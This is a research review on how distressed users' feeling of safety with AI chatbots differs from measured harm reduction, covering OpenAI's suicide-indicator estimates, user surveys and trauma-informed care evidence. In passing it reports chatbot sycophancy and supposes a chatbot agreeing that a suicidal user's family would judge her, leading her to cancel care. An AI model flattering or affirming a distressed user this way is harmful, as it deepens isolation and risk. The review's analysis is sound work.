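# Felt safety and measured harm reduction in AI conversations with distressed users

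## What feeling safe and reducing harm mean here

Felt safety and measured harm reduction are two ways of judging a conversation between a distressed person and an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Felt safety is the person's sense, during or after the conversation, that they can speak openly without being judged, hurt or overridden. Measured harm reduction means that suicidal thoughts, self-harm, death, worsening symptoms or abandoned care are rarer than they would have been without the conversation, or with a different one. Many people who take a crisis to a chatbot come away satisfied, but researchers know much less about how those people fare afterwards, and satisfaction alone can't establish that.

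Petra, an invented user, has had thoughts of suicide on and off for a month. After an argument with her brother, she opens a chatbot at 1:40 a.m. and types for fifty minutes. By the end she is calm and feels that she could have said anything. She gives the conversation five stars out of five and falls asleep.

Petra put the thoughts into words, which she had not done with anyone else. She was less agitated when she stopped than when she started, and she will probably open the app again on the next bad night. If she would otherwise have spent those fifty minutes alone with the same thoughts, the relief was worth having for its own sake.

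No one can tell from her calm whether the thoughts will come back on Thursday, how strong they will be, or whether she will hurt herself in the next two weeks. It also doesn't show whether she will tell her brother, or whether she will keep her doctor's appointment or decide she no longer needs it. Nor can anyone infer from her five-star rating what would have happened if she had never picked up the phone. She might have lain awake until morning, called a friend, or fallen asleep by three anyway.

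### How many people have such conversations

Conversations like Petra's are a tiny share of chatbot use but involve a very large number of people. Most writers start from the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Earlier in the month it was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* pointed out. That works out to about 1.2 million people a week.

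OpenAI called that number an initial estimate that might change materially, and explained that a detector sensitive enough to catch rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had shown no such sign, a hypothetical rate, it would raise about 800,000 false alarms a week, two-thirds of the headline figure. Missed cases have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low.

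The figures also depend on what is counted. OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, meaning a wish or decision to act. The company separately estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Ideation includes thoughts of suicide without a plan, so Petra, who has thoughts but no plan, could add to the message count without being included in the user count.

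Company figures from before October 2025 are scarce because, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. They had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published that May, gives scores for how often the model responded safely in internal tests. It describes high-risk cases as rare but gives no new estimate of how rare. The company's first report on teenage use followed in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story relaying Reuters, the report found that teenagers used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. The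 0.15% figure is now over a year old, but it is still the company's most direct estimate.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. If the rates in that paper applied to ChatGPT's user base, about 300,000 conversations a day would involve severe user vulnerability. This figure cannot be used to check the 1.2 million, because it counts conversations rather than people and because vulnerability in that sense is much broader than suicidal thinking.

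Many more people use chatbots for less urgent support. Stanford's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites one survey in which 49% of people with self-reported mental health issues had used chatbots for mental health and emotional support, and another in which 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used language models for mental health.

None of these figures measures harm, because a person who tells ChatGPT about a suicidal plan may well have had the plan before opening the app. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in a mental health crisis, cites a figure of 12.8 million adults in the United States who seriously considered suicide in 2023. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will meet some people who are considering suicide, however well or badly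 it responds. The 1.2 million are the people for whom the response could matter most.

### The terms, applied to Petra

Felt safety is the easiest of the terms to apply, because only Petra can say whether she felt safe. If she felt that she could speak freely at two in the morning, nothing that happened later changes that.

Perceived effectiveness is a user's belief that a contact helped them or kept them alive. Petra reports it when she tells a friend at the weekend that the chat got her through the night. It often accompanies felt safety, but a person can feel safe in a conversation and later decide it was useless, or credit an uncomfortable conversation with saving them. One respondent in the study by Ajmani and colleagues wrote that the chatbot "acted as a life-saving bridge when I couldn't access anything else". This is a causal claim, and although the respondent is best placed to describe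 what happened that night, they can't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

A proximal outcome is a change measured during a contact or at its end. For example, if Petra rates her distress as nine out of ten before her first message and four after her last, the five-point drop is a proximal outcome. Companies can also look for such changes in what users write, without asking them for ratings. Anthropic ran an automated analysis of conversations in which people sought counselling, coaching, companionship or relationship advice, and found that what users wrote typically became more positive as the conversation went on. Anthropic takes this to suggest that Claude does not reinforce or amplify negative patterns, but the evidence covers only the period up to the user's last message.

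Distal outcomes are results measured days to years after the contact. Two weeks later, Petra has had suicidal thoughts on six of the fourteen days, has not hurt herself, and has missed her doctor's appointment. These distal outcomes are mixed. Usage in the literature varies. Ajmani and colleagues use "proximal outcome" for whatever a person did after the chat, including calling a therapist the next morning, which is a distal outcome by the definition used here.

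Measuring harm reduction also requires comparing what happened after the chat with what would have happened without it. Petra had suicidal thoughts on ten days in the fortnight before the chat and on six in the fortnight after. If she would have had them on nine days without the chat, it prevented three such days. If she would have had them on only four, because the quarrel was blowing over anyway, the chat added two, even though she is better than she was. Distress that fades anyway is a realistic possibility. In the study by Ajmani and colleagues, 40% of respondents had turned to a chatbot because of a distressing event between them and another person, and the researchers note that such users may be coming down from an emotionally charged moment.

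Nobody can observe how Petra's fortnight would have gone without the conversation. Researchers instead compare groups, preferably randomly assigned, in which some people have the conversation and others have none or a different one. The difference between the group averages estimates the conversation's average effect, but it cannot show what the conversation did for Petra in particular. The result also depends on what the other group gets. The same chat might reduce harm compared with lying awake alone but increase it compared with calling a good friend.

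In this report, "harm reduction" means less harm. It does not refer to the drug policy tradition of the same name, which tries to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop.

### Why self-report is not the dividing line

Whether evidence measures an outcome or perceived effectiveness depends on what it is about, not on whether it comes from self-reports or from records and instruments. Suicidal thoughts are private, so the usual way to learn whether Petra has had any in the past two weeks is to ask her. Her answer is an outcome because it describes her life since the chat, and she could give it without mentioning the chatbot. If an interviewer instead asks her, "Did the conversation help you?", her answer measures perceived effectiveness, even if the interview takes place a year later.

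Objective data don't always measure harm. OpenAI reported, according to 凤凰网, that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Those server logs are objective, but they don't show whether any of the teenagers slept, felt worse or hurt themselves. The headline result of OpenAI's October 2025 announcement has the same limit. It was a fall of 65% to 80% in responses that did not fully comply with the company's standards for sensitive conversations. That improvement in the model's text may be a good reason to expect less harm among users, but nobody in that exercise tracked what happened to them afterwards.

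Self-reported outcomes still have weaknesses. People hide suicidal thoughts, sometimes because they fear what the listener will do. Someone fond of a chatbot may give a rosier account of the past two weeks if asked inside the same app. The people who have done worst often don't answer, which can make a group look healthier than it is. These are reasons to ask carefully, keep the follow-up separate from the product and try to reach people who drop out, but they don't make an answer about suicidal thoughts equivalent to a customer rating.

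### Four combinations

A conversation can feel safe or unsafe, and either way it can reduce or increase harm. All four combinations were possible for Petra on Tuesday night.

| | Harm lower than it would have been | Harm higher than it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| **Petra feels safe** | She says the thing aloud for the first time, finds that she can, and repeats it next day to her sister, who goes with her to the doctor. | The chatbot agrees that her family would only judge her. She tells nobody, cancels the doctor, and the thoughts come more often. |
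| **Petra feels unsafe** | The chatbot asks her directly about suicide and keeps coming back to whom she could tell. She closes the app feeling cornered, and texts her sister in the morning. | The chatbot pastes the same helpline message after everything she writes. She feels brushed off and stops looking for help anywhere. |

A single conversation during a bad month is also quite likely to make no difference to how the person does over the fortnight.

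If nearly everyone fell in the top left or bottom right cell, an evaluator could use users' reports of how they felt as a surrogate, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. In the other two cells, those reports are a misleading guide to whether harm was reduced. A developer who tuned a chatbot on ratings alone would have an incentive to remove the direct questions that made Petra feel cornered, and the ratings would rise as a result. How much this matters depends on how many real users fall in each cell, which can't be determined from Petra's example.

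Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 adults in the United States who had used a chatbot in a crisis, and 42 of them (79.2%) were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the conversation. The respondent who wrote of a life-saving bridge was desperate before the chat, steadier after it, and called a regular therapist in the morning. Another was frustrated because the chatbot mostly repeated that they should call a helpline, and they went to sleep without calling one.

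The first account seems to belong in the top left cell and the second somewhere in the bottom row, but we can't be sure which column either belongs in. The first person already had a therapist and might have called in the morning after any bad night. For the second person, sleep might have been the best available outcome that evening, or a better reply might have made use of the hour before it. Ajmani and colleagues treat sleep as less desirable than seeking support, but still as a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

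Some 60% of the 53 respondents said that they went on to use an evidence-based way of getting through a crisis: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. None reported contacting a helpline, although people in the United States can call or text 988 at any hour. The 60% is encouraging, but it is based on people's memories of their single most memorable conversation, with no comparison group. The respondents were volunteers whom Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation, reached through its website and newsletter. The survey could not include anyone who had died or who was too unwell to complete a 45-minute questionnaire.

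## What people mean when they say a chatbot feels safe

The phrase "emotional sanctuary" comes from *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), an interview study of nineteen people who had used chatbots for their mental health. The interviewees were aged 17 to 60, lived in eight countries, and mostly used Pi, a chatbot from Inflection. Most found the chatbot understanding, patient, kind, non-judgemental and always available, and felt that it expected nothing in return.

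That list mixes different kinds of qualities. Patience describes how the chatbot responds, availability describes the service, and "expecting nothing in return" describes what the user owes. A chatbot can have one of these qualities without the others, so two people who both call it safe may be describing different experiences.

### The parts of the feeling

People's reasons for choosing a chatbot over a person are a good guide to what felt safety consists of. Ajmani and colleagues asked their 53 respondents why they had turned to AI in a crisis and whether they had considered anyone else.

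**No judgement.** A third (33%) feared that the people they might have told would judge them. One respondent's distress was about being LGBTQ+, and they had not come out to family or friends.

People may overestimate how harshly another person would judge them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing a recent emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI. On average, they expected the human to be 1.32 points more judgemental. Some then texted with a stranger for five minutes, and afterwards they rated humans 1.23 points less judgemental than before. The strangers had been told to be supportive, so the finding may not extend to a user's relatives. Still, chatbots may feel safe partly because people expect more judgement from humans than they would receive.

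Users can also judge themselves. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a woman who "felt like a loser" for confiding in something that was not sentient.

**No burden on others.** About a quarter of the respondents (26%) in the study by Ajmani and colleagues did not want to burden another person with their crisis. This differs from fear of judgement, because even an accepting friend may worry, and people hold things back to protect them. The researchers note that people in crisis often overestimate how much of a burden they are, so some may be sparing friends who would rather have known.

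Chatbots are always available. Some 32% of users, including people with a regular therapist, had no professional or peer to turn to when they used one. Availability is better seen as a condition for felt safety than as part of it, since a search engine is also always available and few people would say it feels safe. But someone who messages a friend in the middle of the night may get no answer, and a chatbot removes that risk.

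Privacy is the part of felt safety that users can most easily be mistaken about. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), some participants expected stronger privacy protection from a chatbot because it seemed empathetic. Others brought up the risk of oversharing before the interviewers mentioned privacy. Users can't tell from a kind reply how long the company keeps the transcript or who can read it.

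**Control over when to stop.** Users rarely mention being able to stop when they want, and it is not a theme in any of the three studies of users' experiences. The closest remark is from a woman in the study by Luo and colleagues who liked that she "could simply tell it how I wanted to proceed". People may take it for granted that they can close an app, which is easier than leaving a therapist's office halfway through a session.

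A chatbot can also feel safe because confiding in it seems to have **no unwanted consequences**. Apart from privacy, people may worry about how someone they tell will react. A parent might take over, a friend might panic, or someone might call an ambulance. For the respondent who had not come out, talking to family about the crisis could have permanently changed life at home.

### Satisfaction, trust, warmth and alliance

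Being satisfied with a conversation as a whole is different from feeling safe in it. One respondent in the study by Ajmani and colleagues, whose depression had worsened, asked the chatbot how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. Someone can get a satisfactory answer to a question like that without having felt able to ask it in the first person. People can also find safety in a chatbot that frustrates them. Of the nineteen people Siddals and colleagues interviewed, most found a sanctuary and most were frustrated by replies that were irrelevant, too long or too quick to give advice, so at least one person must have felt both.

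Someone can feel safe confiding in a chatbot without trusting its advice. Jane, a 24-year-old interviewee in the same study, said the chatbot felt safer than friends and therapists, but also said, "I don't really trust it for his advice". Another interviewee, Isabel, relied on ChatGPT's judgement when deciding how much contact to have with her parents, and called its answers "pure science". Jane's doubts offer her some protection if the chatbot gives bad advice, but a user like Isabel has less.

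People can want safety from a chatbot without warmth in its replies. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who preferred to confide in an AI expected it to be far less judgemental than a human but very slightly less supportive. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* felt less self-conscious because the chatbot seemed to lack genuine empathy. A chatbot can also seem warm without feeling safe. In a small test for *Empathic Prompting* (2025), participants found a chatbot pleasant and friendly but were less confident that it gave them a sense of safety.

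A therapeutic alliance is the working bond between a client and a therapist. Sandro, 48, was amazed at how well chatbots understood him, but he complained that they suggested approaches and never followed up. He wanted a coach who would check a week later how things had gone. He felt understood, but nobody was working on the problem with him. Conversely, a client with a strong alliance can still dread a session because the therapist will ask about something they have been avoiding.

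### What users did next, and what they rated

Ajmani and colleagues asked respondents whether the conversation had been satisfying, helpful or hurtful, but not whether they had felt safe. They found that 79.2% were satisfied. This figure doesn't measure how many felt safe, although their reasons for choosing AI suggest that many did. Respondents most often used the chatbot to vent (44%), while 19% wanted advice and 11% wanted information, for instance about symptoms.

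Besides the 60% who took a recognised step, 16% (about eight people) went to sleep. Some may have slept because the conversation had calmed them, and others because they were exhausted or had given up on it.

The way the researchers recruited respondents limits what the percentages can show:

- Only people who had used AI in a crisis could take part, so those who had avoided it are missing.
- Readers of a mental health charity's website and newsletter may be readier than most people to seek professional care.
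- Just over half (52.8%) had never tried a helpline, which makes it less surprising that nobody called one after the chat.
- Only four respondents described turning to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Most of the crises involved conflict with other people, a worsening condition or general overwhelm.
- About 70% were 35 or younger, and two-thirds were women.
- The researchers did not collect transcripts, so they could not check what the chatbots had replied.

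The same team interviewed sixteen mental health experts, six clinicians and ten advocates for particular communities, whom it found through Mental Health America's affiliates and its own contacts. The experts saw turning to a chatbot as a way of seeking help, and worried about what would happen if users stopped there. One, who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, said that human connection is worth more partly because it is harder than opening ChatGPT. She also warned that reassurance can feed the disorder, since the relief wears off and the person asks again. Another suggested that the chatbot ask whether the user has a person or place to go to for support tomorrow.

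The researchers concluded from both sources that a responsible reply makes the user more ready to take a positive step and de-escalates any harmful step they intend. By that standard, feeling safe matters mainly for what it makes possible afterwards. However, the experts spoke from general experience and had not followed the 53 respondents.

Larger surveys give higher approval figures, but for helpfulness rather than safety. Luo and colleagues surveyed 270 adults in 29 countries who used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support. 37% called it very helpful, 36% helpful and 26% a little helpful, and only one person said it was not helpful at all. The scale had three favourable answers and one unfavourable one. The researchers also excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice, which would have removed most people who tried it, disliked it and stopped.

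In their written answers, some participants described feeling safe, free and secure, a theme the researchers called "emotional safety and connection". Others found ChatGPT cold, particularly when it referred them to a professional. Nearly all participants still rated it at least a little helpful.

The figure of about 93% for young people comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). In early 2025, the researchers, from RAND and elsewhere, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. Of these, 13.1% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous, and 92.7% of that group had found the advice somewhat or very helpful. Because the sample was nationally representative, it is better evidence about young people in general than a survey of volunteers. But feeling nervous before an exam would count, so the result is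 weak evidence about crises. Black respondents were much less likely than white respondents to find the advice helpful.

In a second survey that November, reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), 91.7% of users considered the advice helpful, but only 25.0% chose "very helpful", while 66.7% chose "somewhat". The researchers caution that such ratings may partly reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of affirming whatever the user thinks.

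Of the young users in the study, 63.3% had told nobody that they asked chatbots for this kind of advice. Many may value that privacy, but it also means that no parent, friend or doctor can notice if the advice is bad.

### Measuring felt safety

There does not seem to be a validated questionnaire for felt safety in conversations with chatbots. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) tested the closest candidate on 1,343 people in seven countries who used AI for emotional support. In that questionnaire, the statement "I feel safe sharing my emotions with the chatbot" counts towards a score for privacy, and a statement about expressing feelings without fear of judgement counts towards a separate score for perceived benefits.

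The researchers based the scores on factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. They ran one exploratory analysis on questions about the chatbot's qualities and another on questions about benefits, trust and use. Answers about feeling safe went with answers about confidentiality, which could mean that users think of safety mainly as privacy. But the statements about safety and judgement were in separate exploratory analyses, so neither analysis could have shown that they belong together.

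The questionnaire also originally included a statement about feeling calmer after using the chatbot. The researchers dropped it because the answers correlated more strongly with how regularly people used the chatbot than with the benefits they saw in it. This is a reason to be cautious about using calm as a quick measure of safety.

Other scales measure something nearby:

- Amy Edmondson's seven-item scale of psychological safety, which researchers used in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), is about teams. A typical statement is "It is safe to take a risk on this team".
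- The Neuroception of Psychological Safety Scale has 29 items on compassion, social engagement and bodily sensations. In *Validation of the Neuroception of Psychological Safety Scale (NPSS)*, it gave consistent results when UK health and social care workers took it twice. Its social questions, as *Validation of the Italian version of the Neuroception of Psychological Safety Scale* describes them, cover having trustworthy people around and being free to speak without fear of judgement. They would need rewriting for a chatbot.
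- The survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked whether people felt less shy, nervous or embarrassed with a chatbot. This comes close to felt safety, but it concerns chatbots in general, and someone could feel less embarrassed than usual and still hold back the most important thing.

The label "psychological safety" can also mislead. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored three OpenAI models on six dimensions of psychological safety by grading their replies in scripted conversations. Such scores may be useful, but they don't measure what any user felt.

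A usable item would cover one part of the feeling about one particular conversation, and people would answer it soon after that conversation ended. It would avoid words like "helpful" and "friendly". The statements below are untested examples, each of which Petra could rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Statement | Part of felt safety |
|---|---|
| I could say what was on my mind without feeling judged. | No judgement |
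| I held back because I didn't want to upset or worry the listener. | No burden (reversed) |
| I worried about who might see what I said. | Privacy (reversed) |
| I could change the subject or stop whenever I wanted. | Control |
| I worried about what might be done to me because of what I said. | No unwanted consequences (reversed) |

If there is room for only one question, "Was there anything you wanted to say but didn't?" may be the best choice. People can report something they did more easily than a general impression, and a follow-up can ask why. Siddals and colleagues interviewed a man who had begun avoiding certain topics after the chatbot flagged a message. He might still have rated the product highly, but his answer to this question would have revealed the change.

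With this wording, researchers can also put the same questions to someone who has just talked to a friend or a crisis counsellor. They should record which kind of listener the person had wanted before the conversation, because Shi and colleagues found that people rated a conversation with an AI more highly if they had asked for one, even though the AI's replies were no more empathetic. To validate the scale, researchers would have to show that people answer consistently, that the scores differ from ratings of satisfaction and trust, and that people with low scores disclose less.

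## Felt safety in trauma-informed practice

Services for people in distress tried to make them feel safe long before chatbots existed, and trauma-informed practice is the best-known attempt. It means organising a service so that how it treats people does not harm trauma survivors again. Hospitals, schools and child welfare agencies have adopted it, and researchers have had more than twenty years to study whether clients do better as a result.

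### From survivors' complaints to six principles

The approach grew partly out of complaints about hospitals. In 1994 the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US federal agency, held a conference at which women who had survived trauma described how standard hospital practices had re-traumatised them. Four years later it funded a study of services for women who had a mental illness, an addiction and a history of abuse. In 2001 Maxine Harris and Roger Fallot set out what a trauma-informed service system would look like. SAMHSA (2014) built on their work in a concept paper whose use has since spread well beyond mental health care.

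A panel of survivors, practitioners, researchers and policymakers helped to shape the paper, and about 2,000 people responded when the agency put a draft online. It therefore records what these groups agreed on, which is different from a finding that the approach works. It asks everyone in an organisation, from the receptionist to the board, to understand how common trauma is, recognise its signs, take it into account in policies and avoid re-traumatising people. Staff should assume that anyone they meet may have a history of trauma. The paper sets out six principles:

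- Safety: clients and staff feel physically and psychologically safe, in a setting that is safe.
- Trustworthiness and transparency: the organisation makes its decisions openly.
- Peer support: people who have lived through trauma help others to recover.
- Collaboration and mutuality: staff share power and decisions with clients and with one another.
- Empowerment, voice and choice: clients help to decide on their own care.
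- Cultural, historical and gender issues: staff look past stereotypes, and the service responds to people's cultures and to historical trauma.

The paper gives high priority to understanding safety "as defined by those served". This follows from SAMHSA's definition of trauma, which depends on how a person experiences an event as well as on the event itself. Two refugees can flee the same country and only one be traumatised. Staff therefore can't tell just by looking at a room or a procedure whom it will frighten. An empty seclusion room may look safe to a nurse because it contains nothing a child could use to hurt themselves, but a child whose parents abandoned them may feel abandoned again there.

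Clients' sense of safety is only part of the principle, which also requires the setting to actually be safe. Someone can, for example, feel at ease in a building with a blocked fire exit. SAMHSA's *Practical Guide for Implementing a Trauma-Informed Approach* (2023) warns that clients and staff may rate the same area, such as the physical environment, very differently. It tells organisations to ask people regularly how safe they feel and how much trust they have, and suggests tracking health outcomes too. An organisation that does both will notice if clients feel safer but their health isn't improving.

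### Why feeling safe might matter

People give three reasons for making clients feel safe, and each needs different evidence: that services owe it to clients, that clients won't talk or come back without it, and that feeling safe is itself healing.

**Respect.** A service has power over the people who need it, and it wrongs them if it humiliates or overrides them, even if no lasting damage follows. SAMHSA notes that clients have often had little say in their care and have often been coerced. It wants staff to be "facilitators of recovery rather than controllers of recovery". This argument from respect makes no prediction about symptoms, so no clinical trial could refute it. How much weight respect should have when it leads to a worse outcome is a further moral question.

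*A scoping review of trauma informed approaches in acute, crisis, emergency* (Saunders, McGuinness and colleagues, 2023) describes a British crisis house where residents had their own room keys and kept up their work and social lives. The residents valued this trust and felt that staff respected and heard them. However, they found direct questions about trauma difficult, and people who had not thought of themselves as traumatised found the questions invalidating. Saunders and colleagues conclude that confronting trauma should always be the person's choice, and that care should not depend on whether they do so.

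People who have been betrayed by someone they trusted may expect it to happen again. If they feel unsafe, they may hide what is wrong or stay away, which keeps services from helping them. SAMHSA's guide gives the example of intersex people, many of whom delay or avoid medical care after undergoing procedures without their consent and repeated examinations for the benefit of trainees.

A Colorado clinic for pregnant teenagers tried to see every patient no matter how late she arrived, did not drop patients for missing appointments, and arranged for each to see the same clinician throughout pregnancy. *Trauma Informed Care*, a draft review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that patients attended a median of nine prenatal appointments, compared with six among patients about five years earlier. Feeling safe may have contributed to the increase, but the clinic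 also arranged free transport and let patients bring their children, which could account for most of it.

Two other studies show how hard it is to test this claim with ratings. In one, researchers trained primary care clinicians in trauma-informed communication and asked patients to rate their rapport with them. The average was already 4.87 out of 5 before the training, which left almost no room for improvement. The other was a small trial of patients who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). After nine months, symptom scores had fallen by 36 points on an 80-point scale with trauma-informed collaborative care and by 26 points with a lighter version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trust in the provider fell slightly in both groups, by 0.93 and 1.64 points out of 40.

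The patients in that trial therefore got better without coming to trust their providers more. The trial had no untreated group and only 36 people in the analysis, so it can't show why they improved. Trust is also only one part of feeling safe. Feeling safe plausibly makes people more likely to talk and to return, but these studies don't show that it is necessary for getting better.

Trauma often involves powerlessness and betrayal, so being treated well by someone with power might itself heal some of the damage. SAMHSA comes close to this view when it writes that "healing happens in relationships and in the meaningful sharing of power". But it also wants clients to have access to treatments aimed at trauma, and argues that a good environment helps these treatments work. Harris and Fallot were more cautious. *Trauma-Informed Care* (Nguyen-Feng, Behrens and Butler, 2025) quotes their statement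 that trauma-informed services are "not designed to treat symptoms or syndromes".

The idea that feeling safe heals therefore goes further than what the founders of the approach claimed. Anyone who takes Petra's calm at the end of her chat as evidence that she is recovering is assuming this idea is true.

### What happens to clients

The strictest review of trauma-informed care found too little good evidence to say whether it helps. Nguyen-Feng and two colleagues summarise the final version of this AHRQ review, published in 2025. It included 12 studies from settings such as psychiatric hospitals, primary care and child welfare services in the United States, Canada and Switzerland, with follow-up ranging from 30 days to nearly five years. The reviewers judged all 12 to be at high risk of bias and could not reach a conclusion about any outcome.

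The approach may still work, and Nguyen-Feng and colleagues encourage family doctors to use their judgement about adopting parts of it. But the reviewers couldn't rule out harm, because none of the studies had collected information on adverse events or unintended consequences, according to the AHRQ draft. One possible harm, which survivors have described elsewhere, is that staff pressure people to revisit their trauma.

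*Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* seems at first to contradict this.

This 2025 meta-analysis pooled 13 randomised trials and found an average effect of 1.03 standard deviations in programmes for service recipients, which is very large by the usual conventions, and 0.72 in programmes for staff. However, the outcomes included knowledge about trauma, skills and awareness as well as mental health. Someone can learn about trauma without having fewer nightmares, so the 1.03 figure doesn't measure how much suffering the programmes prevented.

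The evidence from schools also seems more favourable. Switchboard (2025), a US resource centre for refugee services, calls it strong and reports that 11 of 15 systematic reviews found positive outcomes. But reviews can include the same studies, so agreement among 11 of them is weaker support than agreement among 11 independent trials.

"Trauma-informed" can describe very different services. The AHRQ draft compared seven general models and 24 designed for particular settings, and found no component common to all of them. *Understanding Trauma-Informed Care Across Settings* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a consistent definition. Results from one programme may therefore apply poorly to another, and even less well to a chatbot.

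### Fewer seclusions and restraints

The most encouraging results concern seclusion (shutting a patient alone in a room) and restraint (holding or strapping them down). Perers, Bäckström and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and Strategies for Reducing Seclusion and Restraint*, list re-traumatisation, injury and death among the possible consequences. Chieze, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Seclusion and Restraint in Adult Psychiatry*, report that wards use these measures frequently despite limited evidence that they work. Using them less will therefore probably reduce harm, provided that injuries don't rise as a result.

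One large US state hospital trained its staff, changed ward rules and language, involved patients in planning their treatment and made the wards more comfortable with changes such as warm paint colours, rugs and plants. It introduced the changes in a random order across five units. The AHRQ draft reports that seclusion and restraint fell by 82.3% over three and a half years, and that the fall was most strongly associated with the physical changes to the wards. The reviewers still rated the evidence as insufficient, partly because changes on one unit could have influenced the others.

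Other hospitals report similar reductions, but usually without a comparison group. Of the 31 studies that Saunders and colleagues reviewed, seven used the Six Core Strategies, a programme that combines leadership, staff training, monitoring and debriefing to reduce restraint. Five of the seven reported data on restraint and seclusion, and all five found reductions, but only one had a control group. A hospital is likely to start such a programme when its rates of restraint and seclusion are unusually high, and those rates might have fallen anyway.

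Totals can also hide a shift from one form of coercion to another. *Trauma Informed Interventions to Reduce Seclusion, Restraint and Restrictive Practices* (Kelly, Saab and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine US studies of children and adolescents, eight of which reported significant reductions. In one hospital, total episodes fell from 93 in the six months before training to 31 in the six months after. Seclusions fell from 73 to 6, but restraints rose from 20 to 25. In the only study that accounted for confounding factors, such as differences in age and trauma history, young people in the trauma-informed programme also experienced less seclusion but more restraint than those who had received traditional treatment.

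Even where the reductions are real, they don't show that feeling safe helps patients recover, because a ward that stops strapping patients down removes a source of injury whether or not they feel safer. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to stop doing something harmful, which could help users even if they never noticed the change.

### Treatment that feels worse before it helps

Exposure therapy for PTSD is a harder test of the idea that feeling safe heals, because patients must approach what frightens them. In prolonged exposure, a patient repeatedly describes the traumatic memory aloud and, between sessions, visits safe places they have avoided since the event. The aim is for patients to learn that remembering is not dangerous and that they can bear the distress. SAMHSA's guide lists prolonged exposure among treatments, so the agency evidently doesn't think a trauma-informed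 service must spare people all discomfort.

Most patients don't get markedly worse when they begin retelling the trauma, but some do. Edna Foa, who developed prolonged exposure, and her colleagues reported in 2002 on 76 women with chronic PTSD. PTSD symptoms clearly rose in about one in ten, and anxiety rose in about one in five. These women benefited about as much from treatment as the others and were no more likely to drop out.

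A 2016 analysis by Sadie Larsen and colleagues was slightly less reassuring. About a fifth of the women in prolonged exposure got worse for a time. Across treatments, women who had worsened still improved substantially by the end, but they finished with more symptoms than those who had not. A temporary rise in symptoms is therefore a poor reason to call the treatment harmful, but a therapist should still pay attention to it.

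In a trial published in 2007, Paula Schnurr and colleagues randomly assigned 284 women, nearly all of them military veterans, to prolonged exposure or to present-centred therapy, which offers support with current problems and leaves the traumatic memories alone. After treatment, 41% of the exposure group no longer had PTSD, compared with 28% of the other group. But 38% dropped out of exposure, compared with 21% for present-centred therapy. Support without exposure kept more women in treatment and may have helped some of them, but confronting the memory was more effective.

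In exposure therapy, a patient can feel safe with the therapist while dreading the memory they are about to describe, and that safety may be what allows them to begin. But exposure therapy also shows that calm at the end of a session is a poor measure of progress, and that distress can be part of how a treatment works.

Relief can also keep a fear going. Suppose a man was attacked at a bus stop and now waits there only if a friend stays on the phone. When nothing happens, he credits the call and never learns that he would have been fine without it. The call brings relief every time, so he keeps making it and stays afraid. Psychologists call this a safety behaviour, which is something a person does to prevent a feared but unlikely disaster. Therapists disagree about whether patients should give up all such behaviours at once, since some can make it easier to start facing a fear.

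A chatbot could play the same role as the friend on the phone. Someone who asks it for reassurance before every social event may feel better each time without becoming more confident. This reasoning does not apply to a person at risk of suicide, because the danger is real. Staying with someone or calling for help in a crisis protects the person, so it is not a safety behaviour to discourage.

### Which principles a chatbot can meet

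No study seems to score chatbots against all six of SAMHSA's principles, although at least one developer has adopted them. According to GiveCare's *SAMHSA Trauma-Informed Approach*, the company's assistant, Mira, uses trauma-aware language by default, without requiring users to disclose a trauma. The company also uses the principles in test scenarios that check whether AI systems probe inappropriately or minimise what users tell them. This account of the company's design choices is not evidence that users come to less harm.

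Choice is probably the easiest principle for a chatbot to meet. Petra can decide what to talk about, ignore a question and stop whenever she likes. A chatbot can also be transparent, for example by telling her at the start that it is a program, who may read the conversation and what will happen if she mentions suicide. That helps only if the information is true, and the company, not the chatbot, controls what happens to her messages.

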